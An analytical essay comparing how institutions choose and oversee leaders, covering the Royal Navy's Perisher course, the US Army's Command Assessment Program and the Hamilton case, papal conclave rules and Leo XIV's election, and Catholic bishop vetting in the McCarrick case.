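- History's *Perisher Course* reported a failure rate of 25% over the life of the course.

Three of the four students passed in 2012 and all four in 2013. In groups this small, one more failure lowers the pass rate by about 20 percentage points, so some of the disagreement may come from the choice of years. A captain involved in the 2012 course told Hennessy that the service needed eight officers to attempt Perisher each year and, if possible, six to pass. A shortage of captains could therefore put pressure on Teacher to be lenient, though nothing in Hennessy's account suggests it did.

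### What conduct under pressure reveals

Perisher shows how students behave under strain. Files and interviews can only hint at this, and the students themselves may not know until they have tried. The aviator's reports were glowing because a busy captain had trusted earlier reports. An interview shows how someone talks for a few minutes, and friends can coach the candidate beforehand. After weeks of broken sleep, acting a part is much harder, and Teacher can see whether a student still does the arithmetic correctly, listens to the crew and abandons a mission that has become too dangerous.

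The two methods also favour different people. Rickover distrusted talk of leadership and required almost all captains to qualify as engineers first. Perisher students must show that they can operate a submarine both safely and aggressively, and they rely on specialist engineers to run the reactor. A French officer who observed the course told Hennessy that the British captain is a warrior in dialogue with a scientist, whereas in a French submarine both are scientists.

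However, Perisher is a poor test of honesty, because everyone in the control room is watching the student, who has a strong reason to behave well until the course ends. A captain who later hides a mistake from headquarters, or bullies the crew on a three-month patrol, may have done neither during the course. Because the course is filled with emergencies, it also does not test one of the hardest parts of the job, which is staying alert through weeks of boredom. A sailor on the 2012 course described submarine life as "ninety per cent boredom".

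No published study or official review appears to have tested whether Rickover's decisions or Perisher results predict how well people command. Two American theses come closest. Killila (2006), in *Selection of Naval Academy graduates for nuclear training*, analysed how 1,096 graduates did at nuclear power school. Class rank and overall grades predicted their marks best, while higher ratings for military performance went with slightly worse marks. Polk (2003), in *Effective predictors of submarine junior officer technical competence*, tested the idea, which he traced to Rickover, that people with technical backgrounds make the best submarine officers. Graduates in engineering, mathematics and science did better in early nuclear training, but the others had caught up by the chief engineer's examination. Both theses measured success in training, not command, and neither examined the interviews.

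Accident records would not show whether Perisher works either. Suppose 60 officers pass in ten years, and 4% of them would have had a serious accident in command without the course. If the course halves that risk, the expected number of accidents falls from 2.4 to 1.2, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. The officers who fail never command, so nobody can learn how they would have done.

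Smaller studies are possible. Rickover's office had three independent written assessments of each candidate, his decision, and later the marks of everyone he accepted. If the officers he accepted against his staff's advice did as well as the rest, that would suggest he saw something the staff had missed. The Royal Navy could ask a second examiner to judge recordings of the exercises without knowing Teacher's verdict, and see how often the two agree.

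### Who checks the judge

Even an expert examiner can make a mistake. In July 2016 the submarine HMS Ambush hit a tanker off Gibraltar on the final day of a Perisher course. Commander Justin Codd, the course's examiner, or Teacher, later pleaded guilty to negligently hazarding the submarine. The repairs cost £2.1 million, and a court martial took away a year of his seniority, according to Forces News' *Royal Navy Sub Commander Who 'Took Eye Off Ball' Sentenced*. The judge called his error a momentary aberration in an otherwise exemplary record. The Royal Navy's *British Airways pilots discover more about Submarine safety* (2016) shows that Codd was still deciding who passed three months after the collision.

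Teachers serve for a limited time, and senior officers come aboard to watch them work. But Rickover stayed for more than 30 years, largely because Congress kept him there. In 1953, when the Navy was about to force him to retire by not promoting him, the Senate held up the whole list of new admirals until the Navy gave way. From 1964 he needed reappointment every two years, but his allies in Congress and the programme's success made it difficult to refuse him. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, he removed every potential successor and ignored his own failing powers. Navy Secretary John Lehman finally declined to reappoint him when Rickover was almost 82.

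Rickover took great care to keep his subordinates independent. His representatives in the shipyards reported directly to him, and he barred them and their families from socialising with contractors. But he himself accepted gifts from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat shipyard built nuclear submarines. In 1985 the Navy listed gifts worth $68,703, including diamond earrings and a jade pendant, and found that he had demanded some of them, according to Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover*. Lehman placed a letter of censure in his record.

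A book review on the website NR-HA objects that Lehman counted everything from two decades that could arguably be called a gift. The total averages about $3,400 a year and does not prove that Rickover favoured the company. His office had called for an investigation into possibly fraudulent claims by shipbuilders. But Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep* reported that General Dynamics executives saw the favours as part of the cost of keeping him happy. Nobody stopped the practice while he was in office.

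His successors serve eight-year terms and must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. These rules come from an executive order that President Reagan signed on the day the first of them took over, and the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps the order in force until Congress changes the law. The order also gives the director a say in choosing the people who operate the reactors. The interviews have continued in some form, since an anonymous candidate in Glassdoor's *Nuclear Submarine Officer Interview* (2024) described technical interviews followed by a more personal one with the director's office.

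The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy must both agree to end or extend the director's term. A Navy Secretary who wants a submarine at sea therefore cannot alone dismiss a director who wants to keep it in port over a safety fault. The director has direct access to both secretaries. An officer in the post normally holds the Navy's highest peacetime rank and so has little further promotion to hope for. The director is less protected from the president, who can dismiss either secretary for refusing to agree.

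## The US Army's test for future commanders

The US Army has to fill about 450 battalion commands a year from some 1,900 eligible lieutenant colonels, so it can't watch them for five months, as the Royal Navy can with half a dozen future submarine captains. A battalion commander leads about 500 soldiers, usually after 17 to 20 years in the service, and the Army draws most of its generals from people who have held the job. For more than four decades it chose these commanders from their paperwork. It added several days of tests and interviews in 2020, then dropped them in 2025 and returned to choosing from paperwork.

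### Selection by file

Until 1975, brigade and division commanders picked the battalion commanders under them. Everett Spain, an Army colonel who taught leadership at the West Point military academy, called that system nepotistic in an article for the Modern War Institute. Central boards of senior officers then took over the selection. Each member scores every candidate's file, which contains performance evaluations, a list of past assignments and, formerly, an official photograph. *Reinventing the Leader Selection Process* (Spain, 2020) puts the average time at about 90 seconds a file, so a board member needs almost 48 hours to score 1,900 files.

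Two superiors write each evaluation. A former officer quoted in Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* counted an average of 18 words in the passage that matters most. Boards generally look at five evaluations, so the evidence on each candidate is "the equivalent of two tweets". Some officers told GAO in 2024 that misused or overused wording in evaluations can hide a person's weaknesses.

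The boards are one stage of an "up-or-out" promotion tournament, in which officers who repeatedly miss promotion usually have to leave. Board members have so little text to go on that a single lukewarm evaluation can end a candidate's chances. The tournament therefore favours people who please their superiors and never visibly fail, unlike the one in the earlier example, which favoured gamblers. It may also favour people who resemble the board members, which a RAND study called "ducks pick ducks", according to *Why Some Army Colonels Won't Make the Cut for Command* (Cox, 2020).

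Nobody who has served under a candidate contributes to the file, so an officer can charm superiors and bully everyone else without the board learning of it. In a survey of 22,000 soldiers in 2009 and 2010, 20% said they were serving under a toxic leader. This suggests the boards were missing some toxic leaders, though not necessarily that a fifth of leaders were toxic, because one bad commander can make hundreds of soldiers miserable.

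### Four days at Fort Knox

The Army piloted its Command Assessment Program in 2019 and ran it in full for lieutenant colonels at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in January and February 2020. That autumn, the Army added a version for colonels seeking to command brigades, which are made up of several battalions.

Over three days, candidates wrote essays, took cognitive and personality tests, completed an outdoor obstacle course in teams and talked to a psychologist. They also took a fitness test, whereas the old boards had accepted a signed statement that the officer could pass one. Beforehand, the organisers emailed a ten-minute survey to people who had worked beside or under each candidate, asking whether the candidate should command a battalion. More than 65% of them replied, compared with fewer than 15% for a typical Army survey.

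On the fourth day each candidate sat behind a black curtain for a half-hour interview. Three generals and two senior colonels voted on whether the candidate was ready for command. A psychologist, an experienced sergeant major and a moderator took part but did not vote. Candidates could not mention particular jobs or places they had served, so no one could earn credit for having been in an elite unit. The panel asked about real events, such as a recent time the candidate had helped a struggling subordinate improve. Panel members did not judge anyone they knew, and they voted in secret, much as Rickover's staff had written their assessments separately.

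The curtain did not hide candidates' voices, which usually reveal their sex and sometimes their background. Even so, when the sergeants major were tested, they mistook half of the minority candidates for white.

The Army then ranked everyone found ready by combining their file and assessment scores. By January 2025 the assessment counted for 60% of a lieutenant colonel's ranking and 50% of a colonel's (Byerly, *The Command Assessment Program Decoded*, 2025). Ratings from peers and subordinates made up only 5% of the total (Task & Purpose, *Army will review selection boards that choose leaders for command*), so a bully who had been found ready would lose very little in the ranking. These ratings mattered more in the earlier vote on readiness, where they could prompt the panel to reject someone outright.

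### How far the results differed from the files

The 2019 pilot used officers from the old board's reserve list. McConville and McGee (2019) reported in *Battalion Commanders Are the Seed Corn of the Army* that 8 of 26 failed or withdrew. James McConville was then the Army's chief of staff, its top officer, and J.P. McGee ran the task force that designed the programme. Those who passed moved up or down the list by an average of eight places, and the officer the board had ranked last of 30 came first.

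McConville and McGee gave the average move as 35%, which implies a list of about 23 names. Shuffling 23 names at random would move each one an average of 7.7 places, or 33% of the list, so the new ranking of these officers was almost unrelated to the old one. This is less damning than it sounds, because officers on a reserve list probably have very similar files, and tiny differences in score would have decided their original order.

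The 2020 results are more informative. The 750 lieutenant colonels who attended had all already been recommended based on their files. The panels found 660 of them ready and 90, or 12%, not ready. The Army gave commands to 436. Spain reports that 150 of these would not have been chosen on their files alone, and that the panels rejected 25 officers whose files would have won them a command. The remaining numbers in the table rest on the assumption that the old method would have filled the same 436 posts from the same 750 people.

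| | Given a command | Ready, but ranked too low | Not ready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File good enough for a command | 286 | 125 | 25 | 436 |
| File not good enough | 150 | 99 | 65 | 314 |

On this assumption, five-sixths of the officers who lost out under the new method had been found ready but ranked lower. Most of the programme's effect came from choosing the best of the ready officers, although it is known for catching toxic leaders. The files were still informative, since the panels rejected about 6% of the officers with the best files and 21% of the others.

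Many of the 25 showed strong and consistent signs of toxicity, meaning that they were habitually abusive, erratic or incompetent. McGee told Cox that most votes to reject an officer on this ground were unanimous. Agreement among the five experienced officers who voted is weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be, because they had all heard the same psychologist's summary before the interview. An unfair summary could have misled them all.

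Rejected officers could try again a year later, unlike those who fail Perisher. About 75% of those who tried again passed, according to Pilgrim (2023), in *Army Command Assessment Program ‘turning heads’ in fourth year of leadership selections*. That is not far below the usual 85% for all candidates. The officers may have improved. Audrey Hurdle, a lieutenant colonel whom a panel rejected in 2020, told Task & Purpose that she concluded her colleagues had found her aggressive, spent a year changing how she spoke to people, and passed. Some others only had to get fitter. But the pass rate on the second attempt would also be high if many of the first rejections had been mistakes, or if officers had learned what the panels wanted to hear.

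The best evidence would be how the officers performed in command. Spain wrote in 2020 that the Army would know this within a few years, but it does not appear to have published any results. The Army could compare the 150 commanders whom only the new method would have chosen with the 286 whom either method would have chosen, by surveying their soldiers or counting how many were dismissed. Some 96% of candidates and 95% of panel members thought the new method was better, but these are opinions, and Spain, who reported them, had advised the task force and moderated a panel.

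A test can also deter good candidates. In 2024, 54% of eligible lieutenant colonels declined to be considered for command, compared with an average of 40% since 2019, according to Military.com's *More than Half of Senior Army Officers Are Turning Down Command Consideration* (2024). An Army spokesperson attributed this mainly to family circumstances and retirement, and nobody has shown that the assessment caused it.

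### The Hamilton case

In October 2023 Charles Hamilton, the four-star general who ran Army Materiel Command, which supplies and maintains the Army's equipment, tried to get a subordinate through the programme. She was a lieutenant colonel who wanted to command a battalion, and he had mentored her for years. All five voting members of her panel found her not ready, and she ranked in the bottom 1% of 811 candidates. Military.com's *Army Secretary Fires 4-Star General Who Meddled in Promotion of Unfit Subordinate* (2024) describes what Hamilton did next, drawing on the Army inspector general's report.

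Hamilton, who had watched her interview, complained that the psychologist had prejudiced the panel. The programme's staff gave her a second panel within two days, though the rules required a year's wait. Hamilton called at least four generals who were due to sit on panels and told some that they might see someone he knew. The Army assigned generals to panels only hours beforehand, to prevent lobbying. The second panel also rejected her.

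Hamilton then went to General Randy George, who had succeeded McConville as chief of staff and had the final say over the list. George told an official that he "wanted it fixed". His staff prepared a briefing on the risks to the programme's integrity and then placed her 100th out of 811, presumably ahead of officers who had passed. The inspector general found that neither George nor his acting deputy had asked Hamilton searching questions.

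Colonel Robert O'Brien, who ran the programme, had recorded Hamilton's interventions in a memo. An anonymous complaint reached the Pentagon's inspector general in December 2023, but that office closed the case the next month for lack of evidence. Army Secretary Christine Wormuth suspended Hamilton and took the lieutenant colonel off the list only after Military.com published the story in March 2024. She dismissed Hamilton that December, after the Army's inspector general had concluded that he and the lieutenant colonel had a prohibited relationship. The inspector general did not conclude that it was sexual.

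The Army said that the programme had withstood the interference. The panels twice resisted pressure from one of the 12 most senior officers in the service, but the interference still affected the list, because George could overrule the panels and trusted a colleague of his own rank. A newspaper-style investigation found what George should have found by asking questions.

Hamilton denied any wrongdoing. In a letter quoted in Task & Purpose's *Army fires 4-star general for improper influence in subordinate’s selection for command*, he argued that the programme was biased against Black officers, including his subordinate. Removing photographs from the files and training panel members about bias were not enough, he wrote, because bias had already entered the evaluations and peer ratings. He claimed an officer had warned him that her peers planned to use their ratings against her, and said that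 at least 11 other candidates had received second panels that year. Investigators did not accept that he was trying to expose a general problem, because he had watched no other candidate's interview. That undermines his account of his motives but does not settle whether the ratings were biased. The Army generally does not publish the demographic figures outsiders would need to check this.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, Wormuth made the programme permanent. Under her directive, only officers who had passed the assessment could compete for command, which would have ruled out what George did. The chief of staff still approved the final list, according to Military.com's *In Her Final Days in Office* (2025).

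### The return to files

The permanent programme lasted less than eight months. Her successor, Dan Driscoll, withdrew its official status that summer and ordered a review of whether it measured the qualities that promote "lethality" and "meritocracy". By early September the Army had cancelled it, returned to the file boards and told them not to consider past assessment results. A spokesperson said the decision was in line with a Pentagon memo ordering a review of promotions and command selection, but the Army did not say what was wrong with the programme.

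Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote "Good riddance" on X, according to Fox News, and added that promotions would depend only on merit and performance. Officials in the administration saw the programme as a diversity measure from the Biden years. They had some basis for this view, as one stated aim was to reduce bias, and Spain described inclusiveness as central to the design. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied in Army Times (2025) that the programme dated from Donald Trump's first term. She also pointed out that the Army dismissed a general who had pressed the case of a Black woman whom the panels had rejected.

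Nobody has published the figures needed to say which method finds more merit, if merit means success in command. But the file boards know less about each candidate. The Army could have dropped the anti-bias training and kept the fitness tests and the subordinates' ratings, but it went back to boards that rely on superiors' opinions. The Army personnel message *MILPER Number 26-009* (2026) records that George, still chief of staff, approved the next ranked lists of lieutenant colonels and colonels on 12 January 2026.

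### Choosing and dismissing generals

Even at its height, the assessment went no higher than colonel. Boards of generals recommend officers for their first and second stars, again working from files, and the defense secretary reviews the lists before the president nominates the officers and the Senate votes. For three- and four-star posts, the president nominates someone directly, without a board. An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, used experienced officers' ratings of generals to argue for a higher minimum standard at the first star. *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Hegseth announced an extra step in selection for the first star, a Joint Warfighter Evaluation for colonels and Navy captains.

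In August 2026 Hegseth also personally blocked the promotion of four Army officers selected to become one-star generals, some of whom had ties to generals he had ousted, according to The Hill's *Hegseth blocks promotions of 4 Army officers with ties to sacked generals* (2026). He then removed at least six more officers from the list for promotion to two-star general, according to Scott's *Pete Hegseth Blocks Six Army Officers From Two-Star General Promotions* (2026).

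In April 2026, during the war with Iran, Hegseth told George, the Army's top uniformed officer, to retire more than a year before the end of the usual four-year term. By then Hegseth had fired more than a dozen senior generals and admirals, according to MPR News' *Hegseth asks the Army's top uniformed officer to step down* (2026). In October he removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the military's chief strategic planner. Sylvia had succeeded McGee, who led the design of the Command Assessment Program and left in 2025 after reportedly clashing with Hegseth for months (Cook, *Hegseth fires top military planner*, 2026).

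The administration has given several general reasons for the firings. According to AFP's *Hegseth fires top US army general in new shake-up* (2026), Hegseth said the president was simply choosing the leaders he wanted. Hegseth also wanted fewer generals and said those who "clung to the woke department" no longer worked there. In September 2026, he said the number of generals and admirals had fallen by about a fifth, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"*. That figure includes abolished posts, so it does not show how many people he fired.

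There is a serious case for this power. Voters elect a president to direct the armed forces, and a general who quietly obstructs a lawful policy frustrates their choice. The president also has to trust his generals' advice in a war, and may lose confidence in one who has broken no rule.

Critics fear that loyalty is displacing merit. Members of the House Armed Services Committee, including Republican Austin Scott, warned that George's unexplained removal could discourage officers from giving honest advice (McBride, 2026, *Lawmakers Hammer Pentagon Official Over Army Chief's Dismissal*). Officers who do not know why a colleague lost a post may decide it is safest to agree with the secretary. The file boards would do little to correct this, because ambitious officers already depend on their superiors' approval.

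The blocked promotions of officers with ties to ousted generals are consistent with this fear but do not prove it, since those officers may have had other faults. George's documented failure of judgement in the Hamilton case could have been a respectable reason to replace him, but the Pentagon did not cite it and thanked him for his decades of service. A commander who removes a mechanic from nuclear weapons work must give written reasons for a more senior officer to review, but no such rule protected George as the Army's chief of staff.

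## How cardinals elect a pope

Cardinals, senior clergymen appointed by popes, elect a new pope in a closed meeting called a conclave. They are his peers, whereas a US Army file board relies on superiors' assessments of an officer. As soon as the new pope accepts, he holds "full and supreme power" over the Catholic Church, which has about 1.4 billion members, and the cardinals cannot dismiss him.

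The election still follows the rules in *Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996), which Benedict XVI amended in 2007 and 2013. Many of the rules exist because earlier elections went badly wrong.

### Why the cardinals are locked in

In 1159 a divided college of cardinals elected two rival popes, and the split lasted almost two decades. A church council in 1179 therefore required a two-thirds majority, which made disputed results less likely but deadlocks more likely. After Clement IV died at Viterbo, north of Rome, in 1268, the cardinals argued over his successor for almost three years. The townspeople eventually locked them in, reduced their food and, according to tradition, took the roof off the building.

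The man they finally chose, Gregory X, made the lock-in law in 1274. If the cardinals had not agreed after three days, they got one dish a meal, and after five more days they got only bread, water and wine. Later popes dropped the rule. The Church then went more than two years without a pope, from 1292 to 1294, before Celestine V restored the rule.

The lock-in now serves mainly to keep outsiders away. Several Catholic monarchs once claimed a veto over candidates, and Austria's emperor used his in 1903 against a leading contender. Pius X, the pope elected that year, banned the practice. Under John Paul II's constitution, a cardinal who conveys a government's veto, even as "a simple desire", is excommunicated automatically, without a trial.

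### The rules of the vote

Cardinals can vote if they had not turned 80 before the day the papacy fell vacant. The constitution limits the number of electors to 120, but Francis exceeded the limit, and 133 voted in 2025. Nobody may exclude an elector "for any reason or pretext", which stops a majority from expelling its rivals before the vote. The rule also lets a cardinal under suspicion keep his vote unless a pope has already deposed him or let him give up his rank.

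The conclave normally begins 15 to 20 days after the papacy becomes vacant. Until then the cardinals meet daily to discuss the Church's problems, and those over 80 may attend. The cardinals cannot change the election rules or make decisions that belong to a pope, so no faction can use the vacancy to seize power. According to The Tablet's *A pope of communion*, the cardinals in 2025 drew up a profile of the pope they wanted and looked for someone who fitted it.

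During the conclave, the electors live in a Vatican guesthouse and vote in the Sistine Chapel. They may not use telephones, read newspapers or watch television, and technicians search the chapel for recording devices. Each elector writes one name on a ballot, in disguised handwriting if he can, and swears aloud at the altar that he is voting for the man he thinks should win. Three electors drawn by lot count the votes, three more check the count, and the first three then burn the ballots.

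Secret ballots make votes hard to buy, because the buyer cannot check how an elector voted. Drawing the tellers by lot keeps any faction from controlling the count. If the number of ballots does not match the number of electors, the tellers burn them all and the electors vote again.

Electors may exchange views about candidates, but they may not promise their votes. Any such pact is void, and those who make it are automatically excommunicated. The constitution also voids promises about what a cardinal would do if elected, since a group could otherwise bind the next pope. Vote-buying also carries automatic excommunication, but the election remains valid, because otherwise the losers could challenge any pope by alleging a bribe.

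These penalties for making pacts are hard to enforce. The secrecy that makes votes hard to buy also hides pacts, and the only witnesses are usually the people who made them. A pope can lift an excommunication, and he may owe his election to the pact. A permitted "exchange of views" can also come close to a forbidden agreement. The ban therefore depends heavily on the cardinals' consciences.

### The two-thirds threshold

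With 133 electors in 2025, a candidate needed 89 votes to reach two-thirds, and any 45 electors who voted together against him could block him. Under John Paul II's original rules, if the electors were still deadlocked after 33 or 34 ballots, on about the 13th day, they could decide by simple majority to let a simple majority elect the pope, according to AsiaNews' *Benedict XVI decides future popes will always be elected by a two-thirds majority* (2007).

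Suppose 67 of the 133 electors favour one candidate from the start and the other 66 oppose him. Under the two-thirds rule he is 22 votes short, so his supporters must persuade a third of their opponents or choose another candidate. Under the 1996 rule they could wait, vote to lower the threshold and elect him. They would also find it much easier to wait in a comfortable guesthouse than on bread and water.

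The opponents could foresee all this and might give in on the second day. The rule could therefore decide an election without being used, and a man whom half the electors firmly rejected could become pope.

Benedict won in 2005 under this rule, in four ballots, long before a simple majority would have become available. Two years later he restored the two-thirds requirement for every ballot. According to Agenzia SIR's *BENEDICT XVI*, he explained that John Paul II had received many authoritative requests to bring the old rule back. The obvious objection to the 1996 rule is that it gave cardinals an incentive to wait, and this probably prompted many of those requests.

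*Normas Nonnullas* (Benedict XVI, 2013) confirmed that, after a long deadlock, the electors choose between the two leading candidates, who may not vote.

| Rule, with 133 electors present | Votes needed | Smallest bloc that can prevent a result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 89 | 45 |
| Simple majority after a deadlock (1996) | 67 | 67 |
| Run-off between two candidates (since 2007) | 88 of 131 | 44 |

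A bloc of 67 gains nothing by waiting for this run-off. But the run-off could last indefinitely, because 44 determined electors could block the leader and the conclave could no longer turn to a third man as a compromise. Benedict accepted the risk of a longer deadlock to avoid a pope with narrow support. The two conclaves since then took five and four ballots, so nobody knows how the run-off would work in practice.

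### The election of Leo XIV

Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the conclave opened on 7 May. The next afternoon, on the fourth ballot, the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, an American who had been a bishop in Peru and then ran the Vatican department that helps popes choose bishops. He took the name Leo XIV.

The electors swear secrecy, so most public accounts of the voting rely on leaks. The fullest is *The Election of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) by the journalists Elisabetta Piqué and Gerard O'Connell, who relied partly on unnamed sources. According to National Catholic Reporter's summary of the book, the conservatives' favourite, Péter Erdő of Hungary, led the first ballot. Prevost and Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, each had 20 to 30 votes, although some cardinals had expected Parolin to start with 40 to 45.

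An extract in America Magazine gives Prevost 108 votes on the final ballot. A named elector, Désiré Tsarahazana of Madagascar, also put the total above 100, according to the Daily Compass. Other leaks are less reliable. The Irish Post's *How the conclave voted in Pope Leo XIV* had Prevost passing 89 votes on the third ballot, which would have ended the election before the final ballot.

No reliable evidence shows whether anyone made a pact. There is more evidence about why the favourites lost support. Religion News Service reports that progressives worried about Parolin's lack of pastoral experience, while conservatives distrusted him over a deal that gave China's government a say in choosing bishops. Before the conclave, Piqué reported in an article that Francis did not want Parolin to succeed him. The article circulated among Latin American cardinals who had believed the opposite, and they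 began to consider someone else.

The isolation rules did not prevent this, because they apply only once the conclave begins. Readers also have reason to be somewhat cautious about the book, because one of its authors may have influenced the election it describes.

Chance also played a part. Erdő was chosen by lot as the teller who would read out the names on the first ballot. His voice weakened as he went on, and cardinals later said that he "looked very old". Prevost drew the same task the next morning and read two ballots steadily, including his own name many times.

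The 108 cardinals who voted for Prevost did not decide independently, because electors hear the full count after every ballot. Stephen Chow, one of the electors, said that the first count showed which candidates carried most weight. Some electors who had planned to vote for others switched to Prevost at the end. Repeated ballots help a large group reach agreement, but they also let early impressions spread, so the final total is weak evidence of how many cardinals would have picked Prevost on their own.

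### The Bocconi network study

Betting markets gave Prevost a chance of about 1%. Soda, Iorio and Rizzo, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan, had rated him much higher, based on his connections inside the Vatican. For *In the network of the conclave* (2025), they linked two cardinals if they sat on the same Vatican body, such as a department or commission, or if one had consecrated the other as a bishop. The network contained 188 cardinals, including many too old to vote.

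They then ranked the electors on three measures. A cardinal has high status if he has links to other well-connected cardinals. Mediation power measures how often he lies on the shortest path between two other cardinals. Coalition building combines the number of his links, how closely knit his own group is and how many other groups he reaches.

| Cardinal | Status | Mediation power | Coalition building | Chance on the betting site Polymarket |
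|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luis Antonio Tagle | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 19.65% |
| Robert Prevost | 1st | 2nd | 8th | 1.15% |
| Pietro Parolin | 3rd | 6th | 3rd | 25.5% |

Anyone who added up each cardinal's places in these three rankings and picked the lowest total would have chosen Tagle, with 4, over the eventual winner, Prevost, with 11. Parolin had 12.

They also differ from the lists the researchers released before the result, which came from an earlier analysis that covered fewer posts and adjusted for age. Orlando's *In the Network of the Conclave* gives the top five for each measure. Prevost came first for status and did not appear in the other two lists. SDA Bocconi, the university's business school, later wrote that his first, second and eighth places had been public before the vote, but the paper's appendix shows otherwise.

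The early lists named 14 different cardinals, and 14 names drawn at random from the 133 electors would include the winner about one time in ten. Putting him at the top of one list is more impressive, since three random names would include him only about 2% of the time. But other teams also made forecasts. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Who will be the new pope based on the game theory model?* (2025) named three cardinals, none of whom won. When many people forecast the same election, one may look good by luck, just as one of many managers who gamble may have an outstanding year.

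Soda and colleagues call their study descriptive and acknowledge that it misses friendships and rivalries. Public Discourse (2025) noted that Cardinal Robert Sarah scored well for status but lacked support from his fellow African electors. It added that a simpler count of shared memberships had also favoured Prevost.

Even a correct forecast would not show that Prevost's connections won him votes. Francis had appointed him to many of the bodies that made him central in the network, and the electors may have valued the same qualities that Francis did. The researchers also said before the vote that their model would have placed Francis at the edge of the network in 2013, the year he was elected. The network is worth studying again at the next conclave, but one election cannot establish how much connections matter.

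### What the method rewards and what it misses

The two-thirds rule favours a candidate whom few electors firmly oppose. Parolin was better known than Prevost, but he had critics on both sides. A man may have few enemies because he is fair and good-tempered, or equally because he has avoided difficult confrontations.

In principle the electors also know each other's records over many years, which tells them more than an interview could, but in 2025 this was only partly true. Cardinal Seán O'Malley told Piqué that the vast majority were attending their first conclave and that many spoke no Italian. Other cardinals kept asking Cardinal Timothy Dolan of New York who Prevost was, though Dolan hardly knew him. Electors who didn't know a candidate had to rely on a few days' acquaintance and on colleagues' opinions, which makes shared errors more likely.

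The constitution requires no background check on candidates. The electors rely on whatever vetting a man received when he became a bishop, and on what they have heard since. Investigators could prepare a confidential file on each cardinal, but a faction might gain control of the files, a risk that also arises in vetting presidents. A candidate would also have little time before the conclave to answer a false report.

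Popes also appoint the cardinals who elect their successors. Francis had named 108 of the 133 electors, enough to elect a pope on their own. They did not vote as a bloc on the first ballot, but a pope who reigns long enough can fill the college with men who share his outlook and perhaps his blind spots. Leo has already begun to shape the next election in another way. *Pope Leo lays groundwork for future conclave* (Winfield, 2026) reports that he made Tagle, then 69, dean of the College of Cardinals in October 2026. The dean helps run the meetings before the conclave and is often a leading candidate himself.

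Once the cardinals have elected a pope, they have no control over him. A papacy ends only with death or voluntary resignation, and canon law forbids anyone to put a pope on trial. No law sets out what should happen if a pope falls into a lasting coma. In August 2026, Pope Leo XIV changed the rules for patriarchs, who head some of the Eastern Catholic churches, but not for popes. According to Rome Reports' *What Pope Leo XIV's New Canon Law Changes for Eastern Catholic Churches*, he closed a legal gap that had let a patriarch block his own removal by refusing to resign or to call a meeting of his bishops.

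Defenders of life tenure argue that it frees a pope from pressure. He needs nobody's vote to stay in office and has no later career to protect, so he can discipline a powerful cardinal or defy a government. If there were a procedure for removing him, his enemies could try to take control of it. In 1378, a group of cardinals who had elected Urban VI months earlier declared his election invalid and elected a rival. The Church had two lines of popes, and later three, for almost 40 years.

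This is a serious argument against letting cardinals dismiss a pope at will. It is weaker against a narrow rule for lasting incapacity, because doctors could supply evidence and the pope would no longer be making decisions that needed protection. A single long term, like the eight-year term of the US Navy's reactor director, would also spare a pope from seeking re-election. But a known end date would invite years of campaigning, and the constitution forbids cardinals to plan the succession during a pope's lifetime without consulting him.

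The electors can limit a reign only crudely, by choosing an older man. In the 16 past elections that Soda and colleagues used for their age adjustment, the winners were between 54 and 78 years old, and Leo was 69 when he was elected.

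## How Catholic bishops are vetted, and the McCarrick case

The cardinals who elect a pope rely on the vetting each candidate received when he became a bishop, which consists largely of confidential references. This vetting failed in 2000, when John Paul II made Theodore McCarrick archbishop of Washington, and soon afterwards a cardinal, despite years of warnings about his sexual conduct with young men. The Vatican later examined its own files on the case, producing an unusually detailed record of who knew what and who kept quiet.

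### From a bishop's list to the pope's choice

According to *Appointing Bishops*, a guide from the US bishops' conference, any bishop may suggest priests to the archbishop who heads his province, a group of neighbouring dioceses. The bishops of the province discuss the names, vote on them and send the list to the nuncio, the pope's ambassador. When a diocese needs a new bishop, the nuncio consults its former bishops and nearby bishops. He then sends a questionnaire to 20 or 30 people who know each candidate, and they answer in strict confidence.

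The nuncio next writes a report of about 20 pages on three candidates and says which he prefers. The report goes to the Dicastery for Bishops, the Vatican department that Leo XIV ran before his election. The department's members may vote for any of the three or ask for a new list. The pope receives their recommendation but may choose anyone. When a bishop is moving to a more important diocese, the head of the department and his staff may handle the case without the other members. A bishop can therefore face less scrutiny when he is promoted than when he was first made a bishop, although he has since held power over others.

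Secrecy is meant to produce frank answers, since a priest is more likely to criticise his own bishop if the bishop will never find out. But the nuncio can hardly put an accusation to a candidate without hinting at its source, and informants cannot correct one another's mistakes. A person whom the candidate has abused will usually not know that Rome is considering him. None of the ordinary steps requires anyone to question an accuser or decide whether an accusation is true.

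### The warnings about McCarrick

McCarrick became an assistant bishop in New York in 1977, bishop of Metuchen, New Jersey, in 1981 and archbishop of Newark in 1986. He worked hard, spoke several languages and was a gifted fundraiser. The fullest account of what others knew about him is a report by the Holy See (2020), the Church's central government. The Holy See's Secretariat of State, some of whose officials had handled the case, wrote the report and did not publish the underlying files. But the investigators conducted more than 90 interviews and quoted the most important letters in full.

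McCarrick used to invite seminarians, students for the priesthood, to a beach house that had one bed too few, so that one of them had to share his. He groped one seminarian there in 1985. The seminarian, whom investigators call Priest 4, told a monsignor he trusted. The monsignor sent him for counselling and warned that he might otherwise lose his ordination. The counsellor, also a priest, groped him too. In 1989 Priest 4 told Edward Hughes, McCarrick's successor in Metuchen. Hughes promised to "take care of it" but never raised the matter with him again.

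In 1992 and 1993, cardinals, the nuncio and the bishops' conference received six anonymous letters and one under a false name. Most of them called McCarrick a pedophile or accused him of abusing young people. The writers named no victim and claimed no first-hand knowledge. Cardinal John O'Connor of New York forwarded his copies to McCarrick with sympathetic notes, and the nuncio, Agostino Cacciavillan, destroyed two of his. McCarrick told both men that he had shown the letters to friends in the FBI. The Newark archdiocese's lawyer discussed an inquiry into who had written the letters, but nobody is known to have investigated the accusations.

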